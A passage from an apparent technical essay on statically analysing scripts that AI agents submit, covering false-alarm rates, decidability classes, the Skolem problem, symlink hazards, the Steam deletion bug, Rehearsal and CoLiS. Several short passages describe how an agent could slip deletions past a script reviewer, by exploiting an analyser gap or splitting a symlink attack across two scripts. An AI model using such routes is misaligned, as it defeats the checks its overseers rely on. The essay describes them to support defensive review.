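If harmful scripts are rare, most of the scripts an analyser refuses will be harmless, even if its error rates are low. Suppose agents submit 10,000 scripts, of which 100 can break the rule and 9,900 are harmless. An analyser that misses 5% of the harmful scripts and refuses 10% of the harmless ones will correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 990, so 91% of its 1,085 refusals are mistaken.

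In general, let p be the share of scripts that are harmful, m the share of harmful scripts that the analyser clears, and f the share of harmless scripts that it refuses. Then

share of refusals that are mistaken = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p).

The next table compares this analyser with a sound one that raises more false alarms and a lenient one that raises fewer. The rates are invented for illustration.

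| Analyser | Harmful scripts cleared | Harmless scripts refused | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, false alarms 10% | 5 | 990 | 990 of 1,085 (91%) |
| Sound: misses 0%, false alarms 20% | 0 | 1,980 | 1,980 of 2,080 (95%) |
| Lenient: misses 30%, false alarms 2% | 30 | 198 | 198 of 268 (74%) |

The result depends heavily on p. If half of the scripts were harmful, the analyser in the first row would correctly refuse 4,750 and wrongly refuse 500, so fewer than 10% of its refusals would be mistaken. A reviewer therefore can't expect a figure such as CodeQL's 82%, which comes from an audit of code with many weaknesses, to hold where harmful scripts are rare.

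The choice of analyser depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the lenient analyser to the sound one prevents 30 misses and adds 1,782 false alarms, or about 59 for each miss prevented. The sound one is therefore better if an average miss does more harm than 59 false alarms. If a false alarm takes two minutes of someone's time, that means a miss that takes more than about two hours to put right. Restoring a few files from a snapshot may take less time than that, but recovering from a leaked password, a mistaken payment or the loss of a folder that had no backup will usually take far more.

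An essay in Communications of the ACM argues that missed errors generally do more damage than false alarms, and that analysers should give up completeness first. This is a good default for effects that nobody can undo. It is less convincing for a script that runs without network access in a container the reviewer can restore, where a false alarm may do more damage than a missed error.

The calculation also assumes that the rates stay the same whoever writes the scripts. An agent trying to get deletions past the lenient analyser can look for a gap, such as a function name read from the environment, and then use it for every harmful script, so the 30% miss rate no longer applies. The sound analyser's miss rate stays at zero, provided its descriptions of library functions and the machine are right.

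But if a person checks each refusal, false alarms can also lead to misses. At two minutes each, the sound analyser's 2,080 refusals would take about 69 hours to check. Someone who has found nineteen out of twenty to be harmless may start approving them without reading the code.

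## Which restrictions make a script's behaviour decidable?

An analyser that must handle every script in a language as powerful as Python will either miss some problems or raise some false alarms. If a reviewer accepts only scripts from a smaller class, the analyser can sometimes avoid both. For some classes, an algorithm exists that always stops with the right answer, though it may take too long to be useful.

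Asking whether any run, on any input, can reach a given line makes the classes easy to compare. Many rules about effects reduce to this question. For the rule "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`", the analyser can insert a test before every delete call and jump to a special line if the path lies outside the directory. The script can break the rule exactly when some run reaches that line. For a rule that depends on earlier steps, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, the analyser also adds a yes/no variable that records whether the script has read a file.

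### Scripts without loops

A script's behaviour is decidable if the script has no loops, defines no functions, and handles only *finite data*, such as yes/no values or integers of at most 64 bits, because an analyser can try every combination of inputs. With n yes/no inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. Deciding whether any input produces a given behaviour is NP-complete, which means that checking a proposed input is fast, by running the script on it, but finding one may be slow. In practice, programs called SAT solvers often settle such questions for scripts with thousands of variables.

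Python's integers have no maximum size, so an analyser can't try them all. A script's behaviour is still decidable if the script only adds, subtracts and compares integers and multiplies them by constants.

```
1  import os
2  x = int(input())
3  y = int(input())
4  if 2*x + 3*y == 20 and x > y:
5      if y > 4:
6          os.remove("F")
```

Each path through such a script gives a list of linear conditions on the inputs. To reach line 6, `y` must be at least 5 and `x` at least 6, but then 2x + 3y is at least 27, so no run reaches it. In general, if the conditions have a whole-number solution, they have one whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the length of the script. The search is therefore finite, and the problem is again NP-complete.

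Once a script multiplies unknown numbers together, whether it can reach its delete call can be undecidable, even if it contains no loop. Suppose the script reads a third number `z` and deletes F if `x**3 + y**3 + z**3 == 42`. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in 2019 in which each number has 17 digits. For arbitrary polynomials, deciding whether such a script can reach its delete call is Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem that Brossard used to prove Rice's theorem.

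### Loops and recursion over finite data

If a script has loops but only finite data, an analyser can list its configurations, each consisting of a line number and a value for every variable. It starts with the initial configurations and repeatedly adds those reachable in one more step until no new ones appear. A script with 50 lines and 20 yes/no variables has at most about 52 million configurations, which an ordinary computer can search. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning a modest amount of memory is enough but the time can grow exponentially.

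The nine-line report script belongs to this class when the question is whether it can reach its delete call. The answer depends only on whether each pass through the loop finds another name and whether that name ends in ".tmp". Since a directory can hold any names, the analyser can treat both conditions as yes/no inputs that can take either value, without changing the answer. This analysis cannot determine which files the script deletes, because it discards the names.

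A complete search also works for rules where, in general, no algorithm can confirm either compliance or violation. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 three-state models under his three rules and found that 1,850 never perform the forbidden act, 1,452 keep the secret and 392 answer every request.

Recursion adds a call stack, which can grow without limit, so the number of configurations is infinite even when every variable is finite. Computer scientists call such a system a *pushdown system*. Reachability is still decidable, as this script illustrates if we ignore Python's own limit on the depth of calls:

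```
1  import os
2  armed = False
3  def visit():
4      global armed
5      armed = not armed
6      if input() == "down":
7          visit()
8          visit()
9      armed = not armed
10 visit()
11 if armed:
12     os.remove("F")
```

The user can make the calls nest to any depth, so no finite number of trial runs covers every case. An analyser can instead work out how a call to `visit` changes `armed`. A call that makes no further calls flips the value twice, which restores it. A call that makes further calls of this kind also restores the value, because the inner calls leave it unchanged and the outer call's own two flips cancel. The analyser finds no new effect in this second step, so the result holds at every depth. `armed` is therefore False at line 11, and the script never deletes F.

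This works because what a call does before it returns doesn't depend on which calls are waiting below it on the stack. For each function, the analyser only needs a table of which starting values can lead to which final values. With finite data the table is finite, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case.

A Python list can serve as the stack. The same method applies if a script without recursion adds items from a fixed finite set to a single list with `append` and removes them with `pop()`. If the script instead removes them from the front with `pop(0)`, the list becomes a queue, and one queue is enough to simulate a Turing machine. A recursive function that also uses a list as a stack has two stacks, which are also enough.

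### One counter and two counters

A script might keep finite data plus one counter, a whole number with no upper limit that it can increase by 1, decrease by 1 and compare with zero. The counter could hold the number of files the script has opened but not yet closed. A counter is equivalent to a stack of identical items, so the question is decidable. Answering it also takes little computation, because the analyser can ignore high counter values.

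Let n be the number of possible combinations of a line and the finite data. Suppose a run takes the counter far above n² and back down. For each value along the way, record the combination when the counter last has that value before the peak and the combination when it first returns to that value afterwards. There are only n² possible pairs, so two values must share a pair. Cutting out the climb between those two values, and the matching descent, leaves a shorter run that reaches the same line. The analyser therefore never has to consider values much above n², and its running time is polynomial in n.

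With a second counter, the question becomes undecidable. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters can simulate any Turing machine. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the machine's tape at the position where it reads and writes. Each half is a stack of symbols, and a number can store a stack as its digits, with the symbol nearest the split as the last digit. Adding a symbol means multiplying by the base and adding a digit. Removing one means dividing.
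2. Counters can multiply. A loop that takes 1 from one counter and adds 10 to another, until the former is empty, multiplies by 10. Division works the same way in reverse. Two counters for the halves of the tape and a spare one for these loops are enough.
3. Pack the three counters a, b and c into the single number 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ. Adding 1 to b now means multiplying by 3, and b is zero exactly when the number isn't divisible by 3. A second counter does the work of multiplying, dividing and testing.

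For example, the number 24 is 2³ · 3¹, so it stands for a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0. If `x` is 24 and `y` is 0, these loops add 1 to b:

```
1  while x > 0:
2      x = x - 1
3      y = y + 3
4  while y > 0:
5      y = y - 1
6      x = x + 1
```

The loops leave `x` at 72, which is 2³ · 3². A finite list of such loops can carry out every instruction of a Turing machine. If the script places a delete call where the machine would halt, an algorithm that decided whether the script can reach that call would solve the halting problem. The simulation is very slow, but speed doesn't affect decidability.

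Plenty of harmless scripts keep two counts, such as successes and failures, and most of them are still easy to analyse.

Banning subtraction doesn't necessarily make the question decidable. Ray, who used Minsky's result for rules about tool calls, notes that counters which only go up regain full power if the rules may compare them with one another. One counter can record the additions and another the subtractions, and the value they represent is zero when they are equal. A script can make this comparison with an ordinary test such as `if done == total`. If a script can't test for zero, and can only wait for a counter to become positive before subtracting from it, the question is decidable for any number of counters, but the memory needed to decide it can grow exponentially.

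### Two threads

A *thread* is a part of a program that runs alongside other parts and shares data with them. If the threads have finite data and no recursion, an analyser can still list every configuration, but the number of configurations multiplies with each added thread, so ten threads with 1,000 configurations each have up to 10³⁰ together.

G. Ramalingam proved in 2000 that reachability is undecidable for two recursive threads that can wait for each other. Each thread alone is a pushdown system, for which reachability is decidable. Together they have two call stacks, which can hold the two halves of a Turing machine's tape. To move along the tape, one thread returns from a call, which takes a symbol off its stack, and passes the symbol to the other thread, which makes a call to store it. The shared data can be finite because it carries only one symbol at a time.

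Shaz Qadeer and Jakob Rehof showed in 2005 that decidability returns if the analysis covers only runs in which control passes from one thread to another at most k times, for some fixed k. Only one thread runs between switches, so the analyser can treat it as a pushdown system. A suspended thread may have infinitely many possible stacks, but a finite pattern can describe them all, and the analyser uses that pattern when the thread resumes. The computation required grows exponentially with k.

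Checking only runs with at most k switches is useful for finding bugs, because many bugs need only a few switches. A reviewer who clears scripts has to be more careful, because a script with no forbidden deletion within k switches may still make one after k + 1. The result covers every run only if the sandbox stops the script at the limit, just as it would have to enforce a limit on steps.

### Simple linear loops

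Two counters are enough for undecidability partly because the script can do different things on different passes through a loop. A *simple linear loop* can't. Its condition consists of linear inequalities joined by "and", and its body is a single linear assignment to all the variables at once:

```
1  while x > 0 and y < 100:
2      x, y = x + y, y - 1
```

This loop stops from every starting point, because `y` keeps falling and eventually takes `x` below zero. An algorithm can decide, for every simple linear loop, whether it stops from all whole-number starting values. Mark Braverman proved this in 2006 for loops without added constants such as the −1 above, though Xia and Zhang (2009), in *Termination of Linear Programs with Nonlinear Constraints*, credit him with the full result. *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops* (2014) described the general problem as open and solved it for loops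 whose matrix of coefficients is diagonalisable (a linear algebra condition that makes repeated passes easier to calculate). Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell settled the remaining cases in 2019.

According to *On Termination of Integer Linear Loops*, deciding whether such a loop terminates is coNP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every loop unless P = NP. *Termination of Triangular Polynomial Loops* (2019) cites an exponential upper bound on the memory needed for the diagonalisable case.

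Adding an `if` inside the loop that chooses between two linear assignments makes the problem undecidable. Xia and Zhang proved that allowing a polynomial in the loop's condition does too. The survey *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) describes loops whose bodies only restrict the new values, for example by requiring that `x` fall by between 1 and 5. Whether the problem is decidable for these loops in general is still an open question, but *The 2-Dimensional Constraint Loop Problem is Decidable* (2024) proves it decidable for two real-valued variables.

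A reviewer often knows the starting values because they are in the script, but this makes it harder to decide whether a loop runs forever. If a loop runs forever from some starting point, it also runs forever from any later point in the same run. An analyser therefore only needs to understand the loop's long-run behaviour to find out whether such a starting point exists. With a fixed start, it has to rule out an exit at every step.

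### Does the variable ever reach zero?

The following loop does nothing but linear arithmetic from known starting values.

```
1  import os
2  a, b, c, d = 4, -9, 85, -567
3  while a != 0:
4      a, b, c, d = b, c, d, -9*d + 2*c + 72*b - 64*a
5  os.remove("/home/anna/notes.txt")
```

The script deletes the file if `a` ever becomes zero. The values of `a` form a *linear recurrence sequence*, in which each term is a fixed combination of the previous few, as each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two. The sequence's *order* is the number of earlier terms needed, here 4. The *Skolem problem* is to find an algorithm that decides whether any given linear recurrence sequence contains a zero. Deciding this is equivalent to deciding whether a given linear loop over the integers terminates (*Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories*, 2026).

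This sequence comes from Bacik (2026), *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*. Its nth term, counting from 0, is (1 + 2ⁿ)(1 + (−4)ⁿ). Neither factor is ever zero, so the script never reaches line 5.

An analyser without the formula could check remainders instead. The terms leave remainders 4, 6, 10 and 3 when divided by 15, and then the same four again. Each term depends only on the previous four, so this cycle repeats forever. A term equal to zero would leave remainder 0, which never occurs, so the script is harmless. However, the analyser has to pick a suitable divisor. Bacik uses this sequence to show that powers of any single odd prime, such as 3, 9 and 27, can all fail even when there is no zero.

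Take a sequence whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated root, which is a common type. The *Skolem conjecture* implies that if such a sequence has no zero, even when continued backwards, then some positive integer divides none of its terms. Bacik describes a method that searches in parallel for a zero and for such an integer. Any answer it gives is correct, because it relies on this conjecture and another unproved one only to guarantee that it finishes. A reviewer could use it today with a time limit and refuse any script that is still undecided.

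Algorithms exist for every sequence up to order 4. For rational numbers, *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) reports that the order-4 problem is in coRP, a class of problems with fast randomised algorithms that err in one direction only. A reviewer can rely on an answer of "no zero", because the only possible error is a false alarm, which repeated runs make rare. From order 5, nobody knows an algorithm that handles every sequence. Apart from degenerate cases, which can be split off, a sequence contains only finitely many zeros, but no known proof shows how far along the last one might be.

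Let H be the largest of the order and the absolute values of the coefficients and starting terms. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026) argue in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* that, unless H is very small, every zero should occur before step exp(exp(10 H log H)). Running the loop that far would then settle the question. For the script above, H is 567 and the number of steps has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ digits, so the question would be decidable but the test would be unusable. The argument also depends on an unproved conjecture about the gaps between certain primes. Bacik notes that the algorithm needs this conjecture to be correct as well as to finish. If the conjecture were false, an analyser that relied on it might wrongly report that a script never deletes the file.

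They also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that there is a set containing almost all whole numbers for which an algorithm can decide whether a given sequence has a zero at any position in the set. This isn't enough to clear a script, because a zero might be at one of the rare positions left out.

Bacik described the problem as open in September 2026, and *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (November 2026) mentions only the conditional result. This could change soon. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September, and that a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. That proof isn't enough for Luca and colleagues' argument, which requires the gap after a prime p to be at most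 roughly (log p)². They note that the Riemann hypothesis limits the gap only to roughly √p · log p. For primes near 10¹⁸, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 1,700 and about 40 billion.

The difficulty comes from numbers that can grow without bound. In a language whose integers wrap around at 64 bits, the sequence must eventually repeat, so the question is decidable. *The Skolem Problem in rings of positive characteristic* (2025) extends this decidability to infinite number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0.

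### Why guaranteed termination is not enough

Requiring every script to stop does not make behaviour decidable. Pérez-Acle's function `q` stops on every input, but it returns 0 on all of them exactly when the machine it simulates never halts, so deciding whether `q` always returns 0 would mean solving the halting problem. People often conclude that guaranteed stopping is enough because so many of these proofs rely on the halting problem.

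The same idea works for deletions. In the next script, `state` holds the current instruction and both counters of a two-counter machine, and `next_state` carries out one instruction.

```
1  import os
2  n = int(input())
3  state = START
4  for i in range(n):
5      state = next_state(state)
6      if state == HALTED:
7          os.remove("F")
8          break
```

The loop makes at most n passes, so the script always stops. If the machine halts after 500 steps, the script deletes F whenever n is at least 500. If the machine never halts, the script never deletes F, whatever n is. Whether any run can reach line 7 is therefore undecidable. Every run ends, but there is no limit on the values of n to check. A reviewer who bans recursion and allows only `for` loops over a fixed range gets scripts that stop, but can't count on being able to decide what they do.

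If the inputs are fixed as well, the reviewer can run the script and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle points out that his safety rule concerns one input and his confidentiality rule concerns two, so both are decidable for scripts that always stop on those inputs. His response rule holds automatically for scripts that always return an answer. A finite set of inputs works too, since the reviewer can try each one. But the reviewer has to keep files, network replies and the clock the same between the trial and the real run.

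Fixed inputs don't guarantee that the run is short, either:

```
1  x = 1
2  for i in range(5):
3      for j in range(x):
4          x = x + x
```

The first four passes of the outer loop set `x` to 2, 8, 2,048 and 2²⁰⁵⁹. The fifth pass would take about 10⁶²⁰ steps, so nobody will ever see the script finish, even though it takes no input and would eventually stop on a computer with enough memory.

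### Simplifying a script until it fits

Most Python scripts fall outside all the decidable classes because they use text, lists and library calls. An analyser can still replace such a script with a simpler one, from a decidable class, that allows every behaviour of the original and possibly more. The simpler script might track only whether each file name ends in ".tmp", or let a second counter take any value at any time. If an exact algorithm finds that the simpler script can't reach the forbidden line, the original can't either.

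Pérez-Acle proves that using simplified descriptions to check scripts against a rule is exact only if no script that follows the rule has the same description as one that breaks it. For an undecidable rule, no algorithm can both produce such descriptions for every script and decide which descriptions are acceptable. The simplification therefore has to suit the question. For file paths and network addresses, useful simplifications keep enough of the text.

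In the table, "reachability" means whether any run can reach a given line, and the costs are for the worst case.

| Restriction | What is decidable | Cost | Everyday feature that breaks the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, finite data | Reachability | NP-complete | A loop over the files in a folder |
| No loops, integers of any size, linear arithmetic | Reachability | NP-complete | Multiplying a price by a quantity when both are inputs |
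| Loops, finite data | Reachability | PSPACE-complete | Collecting results in a list |
| Recursion, finite data | Reachability | Exponential time | A to-do list alongside the recursion |
| Finite data and one counter | Reachability | Polynomial in the number of lines times data values | Counting both successes and failures |
| Two recursive threads, at most k switches | Reachability within k switches | Exponential in k | Background tasks that may switch at any time |
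| One simple linear loop, any integer start | Whether it always stops | coNP-hard | An `if` inside the loop |
| One linear recurrence of order 4 or less, fixed start | Whether a term is ever zero | Fast with a randomised algorithm | A formula that uses the last five values |
| Script always stops, all inputs fixed | Everything the script does | The length of the run, which may be enormous | Reading a web page that may change |

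## When can a reviewer compute which files a script will touch?

A script touches a file if it reads, writes, creates or deletes it. How precisely a reviewer can list those files depends mostly on where the script gets its paths and on how much the reviewer knows about the machine.

### Files a script may touch and files it must touch

Let E be the set of starting situations that the answer has to cover. A situation fixes the contents of the disk, the environment variables and everything else the script can read. For each run r that starts in one of these situations, let D(r) be the set of files that r deletes. Then

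may-delete = the union of D(r) over all runs r,

must-delete = the intersection of D(r) over all runs r that finish without an error.

The same definitions work for reading and writing. Without the words "finish without an error", the second set would nearly always be empty, because almost any script can stop at its first line, for instance if a library is missing.

For the nine-line report script on today's machine, the may-delete and must-delete sets both consist of `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`. If E contains every possible situation, the may-delete set grows to every ".tmp" file directly inside any directory, and the must-delete set becomes empty because the directory might not contain any ".tmp" files.

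A sound analyser must over-approximate the may-delete set to check a rule such as "delete nothing outside `/srv/reports`". The must-touch set matters when someone relies on an effect, such as a script writing a backup before it removes the originals. For this set, it is safer to report too few files than too many, because a user who wrongly expects a backup may lose data.

No algorithm computes the may-delete set or the must-delete set for every script. For may-delete, this follows from the script that simulates a machine M on w and then deletes F. For must-delete, it follows from a script that reads a number n and deletes F unless M halts on w within n steps. This second script deletes F in every run exactly when M never halts on w.

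### Where the path comes from

The table shows what a reviewer can compute for some variants of the deletion on line 7, assuming that the script reaches the deletion and that a path always leads to the file its text suggests.

| What the script deletes | For every possible file system | For today's file system |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/reports/a.tmp` | One path | The same path |
| `/srv/reports/eu.tmp` or `/srv/reports/us.tmp`, depending on a setting | Two paths | One path, once the reviewer looks up the setting |
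| Everything that matches `/srv/reports/*.tmp` | A pattern | `a.tmp` and `b.tmp` |
| The path in an environment variable or a file | Nothing useful | One path |
| A path built in a loop | Usually a pattern | One path, if the loop ends soon enough to follow |
| Whatever `make clean` deletes | Nothing useful without the Makefile | Often only a trial run will show |

A finite set of paths can be large. A path with ten parts, each with two possible values, has 1,024 combinations. Analysers therefore often replace a long list of paths with a pattern that covers it.

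An analyser can sometimes approve a script from a file pattern alone, without knowing which files exist. For example, everything that matches `/srv/reports/*.tmp` lies inside `/srv/reports`. But the pattern may still include files that the user wanted to keep. Treinen's *Towards the Formal Verification of Maintainer Scripts* begins with a bug report about cmigrep, a Debian package. One of its scripts removed `/usr/share/$FLAVOR/site-lisp/*.el`, which could include files belonging to other packages. A request can also be ambiguous, as Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) point out in *NaSh*. "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" doesn't specify whether to include subdirectories, or hidden files such as `.system.log`. In most shells, `*` skips hidden files by default, so a script that uses it to delete the logs would leave the hidden ones in place, perhaps without the user noticing.

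When the path comes from an environment variable, the reviewer can make it constant by starting the script with a value they have checked. The script can also check the value itself. If the line after line 3 stops the script unless `folder` equals `/srv/reports`, an analyser can determine the exact value from there on.

Loops are harder, because the analyser needs a summary that covers any number of passes:

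```
1  import os
2  path = "/srv/reports"
3  while os.path.isdir(path + "/old"):
4      path = path + "/old"
5  os.remove(path + "/a.tmp")
```

The possible values of `path` are exactly `/srv/reports`, then `/old` any number of times, then `/a.tmp`. An analyser that can record only how a text begins would summarise `path` as "anything that starts with `/srv/reports`". That summary also covers `/srv/reports-2025` and `/srv/reports/../../home/anna`, where each `..` means "go up one directory", so the analyser would raise a false alarm.

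If a script starts another program, the script's text may show little more than that program's name. Line 1 of the report script, `import requests`, has the same problem. When someone runs a Python script from a file, Python normally looks for libraries in the script's own directory first. If an agent has left a file called `requests.py` there, line 1 runs that file instead of the web library.

### From a path to a file

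Which file a path refers to depends on the file system. A *symbolic link* is an entry that redirects to another path. If `/srv/reports` is a link to `/home/anna`, the report script deletes Anna's ".tmp" files even though every path it uses starts with `/srv/reports`.

Links inside the directory are less dangerous for this script, because `os.remove` deletes a link, not its target. If line 7 instead emptied the files by opening them for writing, and `x.tmp` were a link to `/home/anna/notes.txt`, the script would erase Anna's notes. An analyser therefore has to account for whether each operation follows a link at the end of a path. It also can't simplify `..` by editing the path's text. `/srv/reports/archive/..` looks like `/srv/reports`, but if `archive` is a link, it leads to the parent of the link's target.

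An agent can use links to get around a reviewer who checks one script at a time. The first script creates a link at `/srv/reports/x` that points to `/home/anna`. This only adds an entry to a permitted directory. The second script writes to `/srv/reports/x/notes.txt`, which also looks permitted. A reviewer who compares only the text of the paths with the rule would clear both.

*Mount points* cause similar trouble. Mounting a disk makes its contents appear at a directory, so the same path can lead to different files before and after the mount. If a backup drive is mounted below a directory, a recursive delete of that directory normally deletes the backups too.

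A reviewer can resolve all the links and mounts on the machine as it is today, but the result may be out of date when the script runs. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) presents a tool that runs a shell script in an overlay, a layer that catches changes before they reach the real files, and shows which files each command added, removed or modified. Like any trial run, this gives exact answers only for the file system as it was at the time.

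Even a script's own check can be out of date by the time the script acts on it. Gyawali and colleagues' *NaSh* includes a script that deletes the files in a directory unless someone is editing them in Vim, a text editor. The script looks for the temporary file that Vim creates beside an open file, and calls `rm` if there isn't one. If someone opens a file after the check but before `rm` runs, the script still deletes it.

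The remedy is to make the check and the deletion refer to the same directory. A Python script can open the directory once, check it, and pass the open handle to `os.remove` along with a bare file name. If another program later replaces `/srv/reports` with a link, the handle still refers to the original directory. A reviewer can also freeze the relevant part of the disk between the check and the run, or have a sandbox enforce the limits at each deletion.

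### How Steam deleted a user's files

Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, call "Steam cleaning" a famous example of a shell bug. Steam is a program for buying and running games. In January 2015, a user reported that after they had moved their Steam folder, starting Steam deleted everything they owned on the computer, including the backups on an external drive mounted under `/media`. Two lines of Steam's start-up script for Linux explain how:

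```
1  STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
2  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

Line 1 is supposed to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` is the name under which the script was started, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it. The script tries to enter that folder with `cd` and, if this works, prints the folder's full path, which becomes the value of STEAMROOT. Line 2 then deletes everything in the folder except hidden files.

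If `cd` fails, line 1 prints no path and STEAMROOT is empty. This happens, for example, if someone runs `bash steam.sh` from the script's own folder. `$0` then contains no slash, so `${0%/*}` is still `steam.sh`, and `cd` fails because that is a file. The shell still runs line 2, which becomes `rm -rf "/"*`. Common versions of `rm` won't delete `/` itself, but the shell first expands the wildcard into `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on, and `rm` deletes whatever it has permission to delete in each.

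A value analysis could have reported this without knowing anything about the user's machine:

1. `$0` comes from outside the script, so it can be any text, and so can `${0%/*}`.
2. `cd` can succeed or fail. If it succeeds, the printed path starts with a slash. If it fails, there is no path.
3. STEAMROOT is therefore either empty or a slash followed by any text.
4. Line 2 may delete everything that matches `/*`, or everything that matches `/*` inside some other folder.

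The useful part of the report would be the warning that line 2 may delete the contents of the root directory if `cd` fails on line 1. A search for the text `rm -rf /` would miss this problem, and so would a trial run on a machine where `cd` succeeded.

Writing `"${STEAMROOT:?}/"*` on line 2 makes the shell stop if the variable is empty. That fixes the failure, but the analyser would still reject the script under the rule "delete only Steam's own files". The script might be in any folder, including the root directory or one with family photos, and line 2 would delete whatever else was there. To approve the script, the analyser would need to know which folder the script is in and that the folder holds only Steam's files.

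### Puppet configurations

The analysis gets much easier in a language that rules out the difficult cases. Puppet is a system for configuring servers. An administrator writes a *manifest* that lists packages, files, user accounts and other resources, and Puppet changes the machine to match. In *Rehearsal*, Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha (2015) built an analyser that decides whether a manifest is deterministic. Puppet may apply resources in any order that the manifest allows, and some orders can fail. If a manifest installs the Apache web server and replaces its settings file, but doesn't specify that the package comes first, Puppet may try to write the file before its folder exists.

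Rehearsal translates each resource into a small language called FS, which can create directories, create, copy and remove files, and test what is at a path. FS has no loops, variables or procedures, and every path in an FS program is a constant. A reviewer could therefore find the paths that a manifest may touch by reading the translated program. For a package, Rehearsal gets the list of files from the operating system's package manager, and the list for git has more than 500 entries.

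Even when all its paths are constant, a program's behaviour can depend on files it never names. The commands "continue if `/a` is an empty directory" and "continue if `/a` is a directory" differ only when `/a` contains something. An analyser that considered only the paths in the program would miss that case. Rehearsal therefore adds a made-up file name inside each directory that the program removes or tests for emptiness. Shambaugh and colleagues prove that this makes the check sound and complete for their model.

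The remaining question is whether two permitted orders can lead to different results from the same starting file system. Rehearsal gives this finite question to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Checking all the orders would take too long, so Rehearsal first looks for resources whose order can't matter. It also drops files that only one resource affects.

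To find files it can drop, Rehearsal computes something close to a must-touch set. For each path, it checks whether a resource that finishes without an error always leaves a directory there, always leaves a file with particular contents, or always leaves nothing. If none of these holds, it records the effect as indeterminate.

Shambaugh and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 13 real configurations. Six had determinism bugs, one of them previously unknown, and every check took less than two seconds, not counting the time to fetch package lists. When Rehearsal skipped the test for resources whose order can't matter, four configurations were still unfinished after ten minutes. In an artificial case where n resources all write to the same file, Rehearsal has to check n! orders, and checking six resources took more than two minutes.

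These results are impressive, but Shambaugh and colleagues chose configurations without `exec` resources, which run arbitrary commands. An `exec` resource can contain a shell script, which brings back all the problems of analyzing the shell.

### Debian installation scripts

The CoLiS project studied shell scripts in Debian. Many Debian packages include *maintainer scripts*, which run with full administrator rights when someone installs, upgrades or removes the package. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) analysed 28,814 of these scripts in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*.

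These scripts are simpler than the shell language allows. None contains a recursive function. Only 3,008 contain a variable whose value changes, and 2,300 contain a `while` loop. Of those loops, 93% just go through a list of a package's files, so CoLiS can treat them as loops over a list. Debian's installer also starts the scripts with known arguments. CoLiS therefore treats variable values as known and the file system as unknown, and analyzes what a script does from every starting state.

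It describes the file system as a tree whose branches carry file names. A set of constraints describes all the trees that are possible at some point in a run. For two nodes x and y, a constraint can state that

- y is the entry called f in x,
- x has no entry called f,
- x is a directory, an ordinary file or a symbolic link, or
- x and y have the same entries, except perhaps for a given finite list of names.

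In the success case for `rm /etc/rancid/lg.conf`, there is a file at that path, and the command removes the `lg.conf` entry from `/etc/rancid` and changes nothing else in the tree. In the failure case, there is no file at the path and the tree stays the same.

Suppose a script runs this `rm` command successfully and then tests whether `lg.conf` exists. The script can take the "yes" branch only if the directory has an entry called `lg.conf`, which the constraint from `rm` rules out, so the analyser can discard that branch whatever the starting file system. An algorithm can always find such contradictions, because it can simplify any set of these constraints until they reduce to "false" or to a form that some tree satisfies. Jeannerod and Treinen showed in 2018 that the full logic is decidable, including statements with "for every tree" and "there is a tree".

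Decidability here depends on a limited language. The variables stand for places in the tree, not for file names or paths, so the analyser must know each path as text. The "same except" constraint lists finitely many names, so it doesn't fit a command like `rm *.tmp`, which may remove any number of files. CoLiS also limits the number of passes through a loop. Within that limit, it computes an over-approximation of the states the script can reach. It reports separately when a run hits the limit, and a reviewer who used CoLiS to clear scripts would have to refuse any script with such a run.

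The project translated 77% of the scripts into CoLiS's own language, and wildcards were one of the main reasons for failure. It then tried 113,328 scenarios, such as installing or upgrading a package. It analysed 40% completely and another 12% in part. In 71% of the failures, a script used a command or an option that CoLiS didn't support.

Becker and colleagues reported 152 bugs to Debian. *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts in Debian Software Packages*, a later article on the project, reports that Debian has fixed more than two-thirds of them. But simple checks of the text found 95 of the 152, and the analysis of file trees found only five. In one of those five, a script calls `rm` on `/etc/rancid/apache.conf` and fails if that path is a directory. Few people would think to test for that, so the five may be worth more than their share of the total.

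For a reviewer, the gaps in the model matter more than the number of bugs. The model assumes that no other process interferes, and it leaves out file permissions and symbolic links in the middle of a path. These omissions are reasonable for finding bugs, which is what Becker and colleagues wanted to do. But a reviewer can use the analysis as evidence that a script can't delete something only if the assumptions are true on the machine where the script runs.

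### A specification for every command

Unsupported commands stopped CoLiS so often because a shell script does almost all of its work through other programs. The shell's own rules determine which command runs next and with which arguments, but not what the command does to the disk. Options change the answer, as with `rm`:

| Command | If `p` is a file | If `p` is a directory | If `p` doesn't exist |
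|---|---|---|---|
| `rm p` | Deletes it | Fails | Fails |
| `rm -f p` | Deletes it | Fails | Succeeds and does nothing |
| `rm -r p` | Deletes it | Deletes it and its contents | Fails |
| `rm -rf p` | Deletes it | Deletes it and its contents | Succeeds and does nothing |

Each cell combines a *precondition*, what must be true before the command runs, with a *postcondition*, what is true afterwards. Shseer, a static analyser for shell scripts, uses such specifications to track what could be at each path without running the script. At each command, it works out the possible new states from the specification, so it can find scripts that might delete a system directory.

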